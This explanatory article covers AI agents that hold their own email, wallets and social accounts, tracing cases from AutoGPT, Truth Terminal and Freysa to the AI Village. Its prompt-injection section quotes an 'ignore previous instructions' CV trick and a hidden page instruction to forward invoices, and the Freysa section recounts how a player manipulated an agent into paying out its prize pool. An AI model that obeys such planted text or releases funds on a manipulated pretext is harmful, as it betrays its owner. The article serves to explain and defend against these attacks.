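# AI agents with their own email, wallets and social media accounts, and the move from search to agents

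## What an agent with its own accounts is, and how it differs from a search assistant

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act toward a goal over many steps. The tools can be a web browser, a calendar, a command line or a payment card. Since about 2023, developers have also given some agents their own accounts, such as an email address, phone number, wallet or social media profile. These are separate from the accounts of the agent's owner, the person or organisation that set it up and can change or stop it. The provider is the company that supplies the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

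These agents developed alongside a more familiar product, the search assistant, which searches the web and writes a reply with sources. Both can run on the same model and be part of the same app. But the search assistant takes no action outside the chat, while an agent can send an email, reserve a table or spend money. It is still unclear how much agents do without help, and how far people have moved from looking things up to handing over whole errands. Both answers depend on who set up, approved or repaired the work.

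Researchers proposed software agents for the internet in the 1990s. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described a program that took a goal, such as sending budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU", and chose among tools such as ftp and mail. It asked its user when it could not tell which Mitchell the user meant. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (1995), Etzioni and Weld compared search indexes to taxi drivers, who drop passengers off and leave them there, and their own program to a hotel concierge, who saves guests the trip.

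### One request, four systems

Take a small errand: find and book a room for a talk for 20 people on Thursday.

A search engine matches the words in a query against its index of the web and returns a list of pages, and its main job is to order them. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) describes the standard output as roughly ten pages, ranked mainly by relevance and the authority of the source, and notes that users rarely look past the tenth result and often not past the third. Someone searching for a venue then opens the pages, compares capacities and makes the booking. The search itself changes nothing at any venue. If the room turns out to seat only 12, the venue is responsible for publishing the wrong number, or the user for not checking it.

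An answer engine, such as Perplexity or Google's AI Mode, replies in prose. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines it as a system that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a synthesised response that cites web sources for its claims. First the model turns the request into search queries, often several at once. Google calls this "query fan-out" and gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn, which the model expands into searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. The system then retrieves pages and extracts the useful text, a step that *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) treats as a separate stage. Finally the model writes the answer and attaches links.

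For the Thursday talk, the reply might recommend a library's seminar room that seats 24, with a link to the library's page. The system has chosen which pages to read and which facts to pass on, but it has not reserved a room. It has also written the recommendation in its own words, which makes it harder to tell who is to blame for an error. The model can misread an accurate page, and *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes that a link may not support the statement beside it. The user can check the link, and in practice suffers the consequences of not doing so.

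In September 2025, Kirsten and colleagues tested how much this design changes the results by putting 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five systems that write answers. Perplexity consulted an average of 14 pages per query, Google's AI Overviews consulted 9, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could choose whether to search consulted fewer than one. This version of GPT-4o did well on fixed facts such as capital cities but badly on news. For example, it reported that the boxer Ricky Hatton was alive when people were searching for the cause of his death. Questions such as whether a room is free on Thursday are like news, since no model can have learned the answer in training.

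When the team repeated its queries two months later, only 18% of the pages behind AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search. The models tested are now well out of date, but *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) also found that written answers were less consistent than ranked results when the same query was repeated. Users also see few of the sources. In the larger of two collections in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), 143,249 answers to questions about US home internet contained 396,188 citations, an average of fewer than three each.

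The third system is an agent with delegated access, which acts through its owner's existing accounts. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user.

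On the room errand, the first tool request might be for the owner's calendar, which shows that Thursday is free after two. The next opens a browser. According to Google's guidance for website owners, browser agents can read screenshots, the page's underlying structure, and the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that screen readers also use. The model picks the library room, and the harness, already logged in as the owner, clicks "reserve". If the site reports that someone has just taken the two o'clock slot, that result goes into the prompt, and the model can try three o'clock or another venue. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses this freedom to choose the next step to distinguish an agent from a workflow, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance. A room-booking workflow could handle the lost slot only if its programmers had already written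 a rule for it.

The model retains nothing between these calls. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, so the prompt grows with every step. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. To prevent this, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a threshold. To keep information beyond the session, such as the fact that this speaker always needs a projector, the agent needs persistent memory, which consists of files or records that it writes and later rereads.

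By the end, the agent with delegated access has read private material, chosen a room and a time, added a booking to the venue's diary, charged the owner's card and sent email from the owner's account. OpenAI says in *Understanding prompt injections* that it often designs agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email or complete a purchase, so the owner may have approved the final step. Either way, the venue sees a booking by the owner. If it is for the wrong Thursday, the venue will still expect the owner to pay, and the owner will have to take any complaint about the software to its provider.

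An agent with its own accounts runs the same loop, but it starts with the owner's brief and its own inbox. It writes to three venues from its own address, registers with one that requires an account, collects the sign-up code when it arrives, and pays the deposit from a wallet with a spending limit. When the library writes the next morning that the projector is broken, the message goes to the agent, and a timed signal called a heartbeat can wake it to deal with the problem. The errand leaves behind a booking, an account on the venue's website, and correspondence with a librarian who may not know that they were writing to software.

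If this agent gets the date wrong, the librarian has only an address to complain to. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week laboratory test of agents with their own machines and email accounts, uses "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions. That seems the only workable meaning, because an address cannot pay compensation. Responsibility may then fall on the owner, who chose the tools and gave the instructions, on the provider, who trained the model, and sometimes on a stranger who misled the agent. Shapira and colleagues regard how to divide it among them as unresolved.

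### What each account opens

Email matters most because it opens other accounts. In *Email as Identity for AI Agents*, Singh describes the usual way to create an account, which is to enter an address, receive a message, and click the link or copy the code. An agent with an inbox can do all of this, and can later receive password resets and warnings at the same address. Singh writes for AgentMail, a San Francisco startup that sells inboxes for agents. The Next Web's *AgentMail raises $6M to give AI agents their own email inboxes* (2026) says the company is betting that agents will establish themselves online through email rather than a new identity protocol. In *The next trillion users need an identity*, AgentMail gives the example of signing up for Telnyx, a telecoms company. An agent starts without an address, creates an inbox, reads the verification link and receives a key to the service.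 Telnyx restricts the agent to a trial account until a human links to the account and passes further checks.

The company's larger claims should be treated with caution. Singh says that agents without email are locked out of 80% of services, but the post does not name the research behind the number, and it counts every one-time password as an email when many services send them by text message. Getting an address is also not always easy. Shapira and colleagues encouraged their agents to open accounts with ProtonMail, an ordinary email provider, and found that the process needed significant human help. Agents occasionally solved such problems alone, in one case by comparing providers and correcting their own mistaken assumptions over several hours. The test is little guide to the company's product, which removes this obstacle by creating inboxes when software requests them.

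A wallet lets the agent pay. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, uses the term for cryptocurrency wallets, stored balances that a company holds, and payment credentials that an owner delegates. A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a secret key. Software that holds the key can sign a transfer, the network checks the signature, and no bank can reverse the payment. With a card or a stored balance, the agent only submits a request, and the issuer can refuse anything above the owner's limit. This difference matters a good deal if someone tricks the agent into paying the wrong person, though it hardly matters for a £60 room deposit.

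A phone number lets the agent receive verification codes by text or call, and lets a venue ring back. With a social media profile, it can advertise the talk and answer strangers who ask about it. The computer runs all of these and stores the harness, the memory files and the saved passwords. If it stays on, the agent can work while its owner sleeps. Shapira and colleagues gave each of their agents a virtual machine, an isolated computer in a data centre, which had 20 gigabytes of storage and ran around the clock.

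### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outsider, in an email or on a web page, that the agent treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system to do this.

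The attack works because a language model receives the owner's request and the venue's web page as one stream of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. Database software, by contrast, can keep commands and data apart, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. Developers can mark which passages are data and train models to give instructions priority. David C argues that the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two, and that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. OpenAI compares the problem to phishing and combines training, monitoring, and confirmation by the user before important actions to defend against it.

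The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on which of the four systems reads it. Suppose a venue's page contains a hidden instruction for any AI to forward its user's recent invoices to a certain address. A search engine would rank the page, an answer engine might, at worst, write something false or strange, and an agent with access to a mailbox could send the invoices. CyberScoop made the same point about the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which works with the context and data a person would have, making it a more valuable target than a chatbot that only answers questions.

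David C passes on a design rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger who emails the agent cannot spend its money, so the agent should not be able to spend money while it reads the stranger's email. The rule is sound but hard to apply to the errand described above, where the agent must read a stranger's message ("the deposit is £60, pay here") and then pay. An owner can get round this by adding a separate approval step, but the agent then loses some of the independence that made it attractive.

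### Delegated access compared with own accounts

Delegated access exposes more of the owner's life. An agent checking whether its owner is free one afternoon may see medical appointments in the calendar. OpenClaw, the open-source harness that Shapira and colleagues used, would by default have access to every local file, credential and service if a person installed it on an everyday computer. The researchers ran it on separate machines instead, where an owner could grant one permission at a time, such as reading a Google Calendar but not editing it. This setup combines the agent's own machine with delegated access to one account. Such combinations are likely to be common because an agent that knows nothing about its owner cannot do much for them. The agent's own inbox also creates a privacy problem, because it collects whatever other people send.

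The worst arrangement for traceability is an agent that passes for its owner. Websites and apps commonly grant limited access through a standard called OAuth, in which the user approves a request and the app receives a token, a digital pass that it shows to the service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when developers apply OAuth to agents unchanged, the agent either replays the user's token, so that its actions look like the user's, or gets a broad permanent key. In both cases, the record no longer shows who did what. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that acts on it, which can make delegated access traceable too.

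Separate accounts produce a cleaner log of the agent's actions, which is Singh's best argument for giving each agent its own inbox. But a log of what an address did does not show who the agent was acting for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which sets the limits of the agent's authority. An email address alone provides neither. Even the basic design of agent identity was unsettled in February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST, the US standards agency, asked what information an agent's identity must contain and whether it should be fixed or last only for one task.

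If an attacker takes control of an agent, separate accounts usually limit the loss. David C judges the risk by the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. With delegated access to the owner's main mailbox, an attacker could do serious damage, because password resets for the owner's other accounts arrive there. With separate accounts, the attacker gets the wallet balance, the agent's correspondence and registrations, and a plausible address for deceiving the people the agent writes to. An owner loses this protection by forwarding passwords to the agent or connecting its wallet to a main bank account. A separate address also doesn't stop attackers from reaching the agent, since anyone can write to it, just as anyone can write to an owner whose mail an agent reads.

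The arrangements also differ in who appears to be speaking. A message sent through delegated access appears under the owner's name, whether or not the owner has read it. *AI agents over email* contrasts the reply suggestions in ordinary mail programs, which help a person write, with an agent that has its own mailbox and takes part in the thread, where people can copy it in or address it directly. This is more honest in one respect, since the recipient can tell the agent's messages from the owner's, but a name and an address do not reveal that the sender is software. The technical checks on email do not help much. They let the receiving server confirm that a message came from, say, a company's domain, as Singh explains, but they cannot show whether anyone at the company approved the words.

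### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person directing, approving or repairing its work. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars into a scale of six:

- L0, no autonomy: a factory arm repeats fixed motions even if the part is missing.
- L1, support: a grammar checker suggests corrections and changes nothing until the user approves.
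- L2, occasional autonomy: a robot vacuum cleans a room alone, but needs a person to get past new obstacles or to resume after a pause.
- L3, limited autonomy: a surgical robot sutures a wound alone and calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding.
- L4, full autonomy under constraints: a warehouse robot runs the inventory inside a fence, and supervisors can override it.
- L5, full autonomy: a digital agronomist manages planting, irrigation and harvest and revises its own long-term strategy without oversight.

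The step from L2 to L3 matters most for agents with accounts. At both levels the system works alone for a while and sometimes needs a person, but an L3 system recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control back. If the library's booking form included a clause making the hirer liable for damage to the building, an L2 agent might tick the box to complete the booking, while an L3 agent would stop and ask. Shapira and colleagues stress that getting stuck and waiting does not count as L3, because the agent has to monitor its own limits. They placed their agents, which could send email, run commands and manage files, at L2. Mirsky, who invented the scale, was a member of the team, so the classification at least reflects his understanding of it.

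Autonomy is distinct from capability, although the two overlap at L3, where knowing when to stop is a skill that a model may lack. The other levels on the scale differ mostly in what the agent is permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) shows this more clearly by defining its levels by the user's role. At its highest level, the user can watch a log of the agent's activity but can't give input or change its course. An owner could give a weak model that much autonomy, even if it did the job badly, or require the best model available to ask before every click.

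Holding an account is a third characteristic, and agents that have one differ in how independently they act. Mao and colleagues describe a range for agents that can transact, from an agent with a wallet that makes only the types of payment its owner approved in advance to one that manages a portfolio with nobody reviewing individual transactions. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' test had email accounts, computers that ran continuously and the ability to rewrite their own instructions. People still initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents readily asked for detailed directions, even when their owners had told them to act alone. Faulty scheduling software partly explains this, but even after it was repaired, the researchers did not see agents organise longer work for themselves unless explicitly told to.

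## The first programs with public accounts and crypto wallets, 2023–2024

### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

AutoGPT was one of the first widely available programs meant to organise long tasks by itself. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released it on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's GPT-4 came out. A user gave the agent a name, a role and an objective with up to five sub-goals. The language model split the objective into sub-tasks and chose a tool for the first one, such as web search or file saving. AutoGPT ran the tool, put the result and the model's earlier output into the next prompt, and repeated the cycle.

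Feeding the model's output back to it let AutoGPT carry out many steps in a row, but it also let mistakes build up. One user had it research the best headphones. In a task like this, if the model mistakes a discontinued pair for a current one, the mistake goes into the next prompt as a finding, and later steps rely on it. Someone chatting with the same model would have a chance to correct it. AutoGPT also lost track of what it had already done. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the model's limited context window. Once the early steps had dropped out of the prompt, the model could propose the same search again, get the same result and repeat the cycle indefinitely.

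Each round of AutoGPT's work called GPT-4, which cost at least $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. A round that sent 4,000 tokens and got 500 back cost 15 cents at those rates, and fifty such rounds in a pointless loop cost $7.50. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware thought AutoGPT might be "too autonomous to be useful", because it didn't ask questions when a request was unclear. It fell short of L3 on Mirsky's scale because it did not stop and ask when it should have.

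ChaosGPT, an early case of a public profile run for an agent, appeared within days of AutoGPT's release. Someone set up AutoGPT with five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons, and its account on Twitter (now X) posted insults about humankind. The episode got a lot of attention, but a person had written the goals, and any chatbot could have produced a similar search and similar tweets if asked.

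### Truth Terminal

The next well-known case began as an art project. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer, lives in rural New Zealand and likes to tinker with language models, Helm reported for The Information. In early 2024 he set two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talking to each other endlessly and published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one, the two models invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene image that circulated on the early internet.

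Ayrey then tried to train a model on his own chats with Claude so that it could take his side of the conversation. Blake Dodge reports in *Slop World*, an article for the newsletter Pirate Wires, that a coding error filled most of the training data with exchanges in which Claude refused to go along with something Ayrey had said. The resulting model was a crude, attention-seeking version of him that posted about goatse and not wanting to be deleted. It ran on Meta's openly available Llama model with 70 billion parameters. About 500 megabytes of text were enough to train it, according to *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview by the non-profit CIP. Ayrey called it Truth Terminal and gave it an account on X in mid-2024.

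The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with the account in its first weeks. The account posted a bitcoin address and asked for money for a processor of its own, "AI tunings" and a token of appreciation for its creator. Andreessen sent about $50,000, which he later described as an unconditional research grant to both the account and Ayrey. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the payment to 9 July 2024.

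In October an anonymous outsider created a memecoin called GOAT, short for Goatseus Maximus. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token based on a joke, with no product behind it, and the website Pump.fun lets anyone make one. The creator tagged Truth Terminal in a post, and the account endorsed the token. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* quotes Ayrey as saying that the bot "didn't actually make it". GOAT's market capitalisation passed $300 million that week and, by Dodge's account, later reached $1.3 billion. Market capitalisation is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, rather than the total anyone was paid for them.

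Sources differ on how the posts reached X. In the CIP interview, Ayrey describes selecting among branches of the model's output and steering towards those he found most novel. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* (2024) describes a person copying the model's text and posting it by hand. But Ayrey has also said that he monitored the posts in case he needed to stop something racist and had deleted only two, which suggests looser supervision. These descriptions may refer to different periods. In each version, the model wrote the words and Ayrey could decide which ones the public saw. He told Pirate Wires that he did not let Truth Terminal tweet some things.

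The wallet was Ayrey's too. He confirmed that he had created the bitcoin wallet, and DL News reported that he appeared to have created a second one, which received the donated GOAT. Protos reported that he could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. According to Dodge, a hacker who got into Ayrey's accounts promoted tokens to followers and gambled away the proceeds. Other people could influence the bot's posts without access to its account. It once posted about a token after a stranger threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave, and Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto traders. In January 2025 he set up a foundation so that the AI could enter into contracts, with human custodians acting for it.

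### How sealed hardware hides a key from its deployer

Truth Terminal's followers had no way to check how much of what it did was Ayrey's doing. Nous Research, a company that develops open models, and the Teleport team at Flashbots, a crypto research group, tried to solve this with an agent called TEE_HEE. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates it to 29 October 2024. The agent ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data even from the machine's administrator. A program in a TEE can generate a wallet key and sign payments with it without ever revealing the key, so even the person who deployed the program can't copy it.

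An X account is harder to hand over, because its creator already knows the password and can usually reset it. The TEE_HEE team therefore began with an email account from a provider that allowed accounts with no recovery option. They gave the login to the program in the TEE. The program checked that no recovery address existed and changed the password to one it had generated. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, linked the account to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session that would have let a person back in. After that it posted every 30 minutes.

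Outsiders can check this through remote attestation. The chip produces a signed certificate containing a fingerprint of the exact software running in the TEE. Anyone can compute a fingerprint from the published code and check whether the two match. TEE_HEE's certificate also contained the name of its X account, and the program could produce the certificate only after changing the account's password.

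The guarantee covers less than the phrase "truly autonomous" suggests. Nous Research acknowledged that the team could shut down the agent by turning off the one machine it ran on. The program was also written to reveal its passwords after seven days so that a person could recover the account. The language model ran elsewhere, through a service called OpenRouter, which the team had to trust to pass on the model's real answers. Anyone checking the certificate must also trust the chip's manufacturer, whose signature it carries. The hardware can prove which program is running, but not that the program is well designed or that the model will resist someone trying to manipulate it.

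*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, considers two other ways to protect a key: having several machines run copies of the agent and sign jointly, or requiring a mathematical proof that the agent's code produced a transaction. The first multiplies the running costs, and the second is still very hard for large models. Sealed hardware was the practical choice for most of the projects that followed.

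### Luna and Freysa

Luna was a virtual pop idol on Virtuals, a platform where people create agents and trade tokens tied to them. Luna had over a million followers on TikTok, an X account that replied to people who tagged it, and a wallet on Base, a low-cost network built on Ethereum. In a campaign called #LunaMuralChallenge, Luna picked winners and paid them from the wallet. Enthusiasts called this the first time an AI had hired people and paid them in cryptocurrency.

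The payments were real, but "hired" overstates what happens in a prize contest, and it is unclear how much of the contest the software ran. The blockchain records which key signed a payment, but not whether the model chose the winner, an employee approved the choice, or staff held a copy of the key. Descriptions of Luna "controlling" its wallet don't answer these questions. Its posts may have come straight from the model or passed through an editor, and whoever ran its servers could turn it off.

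Freysa, launched in November 2024, was a game in which players paid to send messages to an AI agent, trying to persuade it to release a prize pool it controlled. The developers had instructed the agent never to do so. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, and each message raised the price of the next by 0.78%, up to a cap of $4,500. The pool received 70% of the fees. Players tried posing as security auditors and appealing to a higher purpose, but these attempts failed.

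The 482nd attempt, by a player known as p0pular.eth, won the prize. The agent had a function called "approveTransfer", intended for paying out the prize. The player got the model to treat the function as a way to authorise incoming money, and then offered to donate $100. The model called the function to accept the donation and paid out $47,316 instead. Keeping the key secret would not have prevented this, because the software that was entitled to sign made the transfer itself, treating it as an incoming payment.

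Two more rounds ended in much the same way. The second paid $12,920, and the developers lowered the maximum price of a message to $20. The third paid $20,843, and players had to get the model to say "I love you". The Block interviewed the agent by email afterwards for *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The developers passed on the questions and answers, so the interview is poor evidence of what the agent could do alone, but the model wrote its own replies to players in the game. A person vetting each reply would have spoiled the game, and would presumably have caught the $100 trick.

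By February 2025 Freysa's keys were in sealed hardware at Amazon's cloud service. *Freysa*, a largely admiring newsletter post by onchainlu, explains that a committee had to approve each update by a minimum number of votes, after which a new sealed program checked the old one's records and generated fresh keys. This would stop a single developer from quietly rewriting the agent, but it does not show who held the key in the first game three months earlier. People also still paid for the agent's access to outside services, so they could stop it by not paying.

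### Spore.fun

Spore.fun went furthest in trying to remove human involvement. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a company that hosts programs in sealed hardware, launched it on 25 December 2024 with the rule that only AI may create AI. Each agent launched its own token on Pump.fun, posted on X to attract buyers, and paid for its computing from its token holdings. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The software copied the agent's settings, randomly changed some, such as how often to post, and used the altered settings to start one or more new agents. An agent that did not reach the target within a set time, for example 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

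In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months, collecting posts and blockchain records and interviewing two of its developers. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, followed by six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were dead, but the original was still running, with a wallet worth about $114,000.

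The main threat was "snipers", traders and bots that watched the parent's wallet and bought up a child's token the instant it appeared, leaving little for anyone else. Snipers wiped out the first launches. The developers then released a patch that spread the money over seven candidate launches and kept the one the snipers had touched least, but ordinary buyers complained. A third version launched candidates at random, dropped any with suspicious buying, and published the address only once trading looked normal. Hu and Rong compare this arms race to evolution, but acknowledge that people wrote the defences, without which later generations would probably not have survived.

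Token holders also voted on the traits of an agent's children, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). The original agent made 17,214 posts between January and April 2025, about 94% of them replies. Its memory stored whatever people wrote to it, and trolls found that they could repeat an insult until the agent began using it. Adam and Eve started with identical settings, but when a developer suggested letting the community design their offspring, posts from Adam's account rejected the idea and posts from Eve's welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate conversation histories and to chance, since neither the posts nor their causes reveal a settled preference. Tong then wrote two different sets of rules for their descendants, based on the disagreement.

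The agents' passwords and wallet keys were generated inside the sealed hardware, and the model wrote the posts without reported approval by staff. But the developers kept a kill switch that could end any agent. X could also cut the agents off, since it limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day and required those using its developer tools to have a verified phone number. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a piece of speculative design, warn of agents that nobody can stop, with responsibility spread over model providers, chip makers, hosts and token holders. They offer Spore.fun as evidence that such agents already exist. It is better evidence that responsibility is spread out than that nobody can stop the agents, because Hu's earlier study describes the kill switch.

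### What people believed, and where the money came from

For a few days in October 2024, many people on X believed that an AI had launched its own currency and was getting rich. An account known for alarming posts about AI had written that Andreessen sent money to help an agent "escape into the wild" and that the agent then "spawned" GOAT. The token doubled in value by the end of the day. Some readers saw early signs of something people had long feared, that a persuasive AI would talk people into giving it resources. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* was more optimistic, concluding that crypto might be useful for AI after all.

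In quick rebuttals, the blog amistrongeryet argued that this was a story about crypto, and Protos pointed out that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to a person. This seems right about the money and the token. The fear about persuasion has slightly more support, since Ayrey told CIP that the model's humour had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf. But he was choosing among its outputs, so it is hard to separate the effect of the model's humour from that of his own taste.

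Even after the original story had been corrected, Hu and Rong still stated in 2025 that Truth Terminal had issued GOAT itself. They also credit its success with inspiring ElizaOS, the open-source harness that Spore.fun used, and report thousands of agents listed on a single trading site. Each new agent was now likely to attract a token whether its makers wanted one or not. Nous Research stated that TEE_HEE had no connection with any token, but according to Phala's timeline, a stranger launched one 89 minutes after the agent went live.

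Very little of the money these agents received was payment for work. In October 2024 Truth Terminal's crypto holdings were worth roughly $500,000, about ten times Andreessen's grant, and Daily Dot reported that they came from donations by memecoin traders. The traders hoped that a mention from the account would raise the price of their tokens. Their donations resembled payments for advertising, though nobody had agreed to provide any. The donated tokens would have lost much of their value if Ayrey had tried to sell them all at once. Spore.fun's agents were designed to earn enough to cover their own running costs, but their earnings came from speculators who bought the agents' tokens.

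Freysa came closest to selling something, because people paid to play. If 30% of the fees stayed outside the prize pool, the first game left at most about $20,000 for the project and its players to share. By February 2025 the first five contests had paid out about $103,000, while the Freysa token had a market capitalisation of about $221 million, some 2,000 times as much. The token had fallen 64% from its peak, and the main Virtuals token had fallen 78%. Three months later, MergerLinks' *The investors completed the $30m funding round in Eternis AI* (2025) reported that Coinbase Ventures and others had invested $30 million in Eternis AI, whose founder created Freysa. The investment backed the people building agents and went to a company with directors and a bank account.

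## Agents given a computer and an email address, late 2024 to 2026

Truth Terminal and its successors acted through functions that programmers had each written for a single task, such as posting to X or signing a payment. Most websites and office programs offer agents no such functions. In late 2024 AI companies began releasing models that could use ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In April 2025 a charity gave several models their own computers and email addresses and let the public watch.

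### How a model operates a computer

An agent that operates a computer runs the same loop as Codex, but its tools are a mouse and keyboard, and each result comes back as a screenshot. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes a harness that sends the model a screenshot, the goal and a list of permitted actions. The model picks one action in a fixed format, such as clicking at a point 640 pixels across and 410 down. The harness clicks there, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. If the click opened the wrong menu, the model can see that in the new screenshot and close it.

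Some agents also receive the accessibility tree that screen readers use. *Agent S* (2024), an early open-source system, used both the tree and the screenshot. When the tree lists a button's position, the model does not have to estimate it from the screenshot. But the tree is not always complete or accurate, whereas a screenshot shows whatever a person would see.

Early models were bad at finding the right spot on the screen, and often did not know how a particular program worked. A click that misses by a few pixels may leave the screen unchanged, as if the program had frozen. In mid-2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in an online shop because it kept missing the buttons. It recorded the misses in its memory as faults in the system. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, suggests that these notes led it to treat the next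 misclick as a fault too. The people running the experiment eventually added a line to the Gemini agents' prompts telling them to always look up an element's coordinates before clicking on it.

### The first products and their scores

Anthropic released computer use to developers in October 2024, with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which operated a web browser for subscribers paying $200 a month. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, as an example of the shift from text-only tests to direct control of the screen. In July 2025 OpenAI added browser control to its chatbot as ChatGPT agent, so a user could look something up and ask the agent to act on it in the same conversation. Users logged in to websites themselves, so these agents mostly used their users' accounts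 rather than their own.

The usual test of this ability is *OSWorld* (2024), a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says about a third involve more than one program, for example downloading a file and then processing it elsewhere. People completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model of April 2024 completed 12%, according to the benchmark's abstract as reproduced by LLM Stats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% using screenshots alone.

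XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, later fixed more than 300 problems with it, including tasks that had broken because websites changed. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the repaired version. That is well above the human baseline, although the baseline comes from the original version.

These tasks typically take a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. XLANG Lab and its collaborators therefore built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which has 108 longer tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a new message that arrives partway through, and ask the user about a discrepancy. Two people worked through each task before the researchers accepted it, so people can do all of them.

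In June 2026 Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the partial credit on these tasks but fully completed only 20.6% of them. The agents dropped constraints, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. These errors had replaced clicking as the main difficulty. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

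Scores have risen quickly since then. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed partial scores on a subset of OSWorld 2.1, an updated version: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agents have also become faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

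The share of tasks an agent completes in full is a better guide than partial credit to whether someone can hand over a task without checking the result. An accounts department, for example, will reject an expense claim for the wrong amount even if the agent filled in everything else correctly. In Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a comparison of published results, the highest full-completion rate on these long tasks is 41.7%, for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, though Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. The next highest is 32%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

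### The AI Village

The AI Village gives agents a vague goal and access to the open internet, whereas benchmarks give them a clear task and a prepared computer. AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, has run the Village every weekday since April 2025. The idea came from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming what they did.

The Village began with four agents, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and two versions of Claude, which ran for two hours a day. The organisers have since added models as companies released them, including some from Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026), Kozobarich, an outside observer, counts 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

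Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account with a Gmail address, and access to a group chat. The organisers create the Google accounts, so the agents don't have to go through the sign-up process that Shapira and colleagues' agents struggled with. An agent can then use "Sign in with Google" to join other services, and some have joined Substack, Twitter and Printful, a company that prints and ships merchandise.

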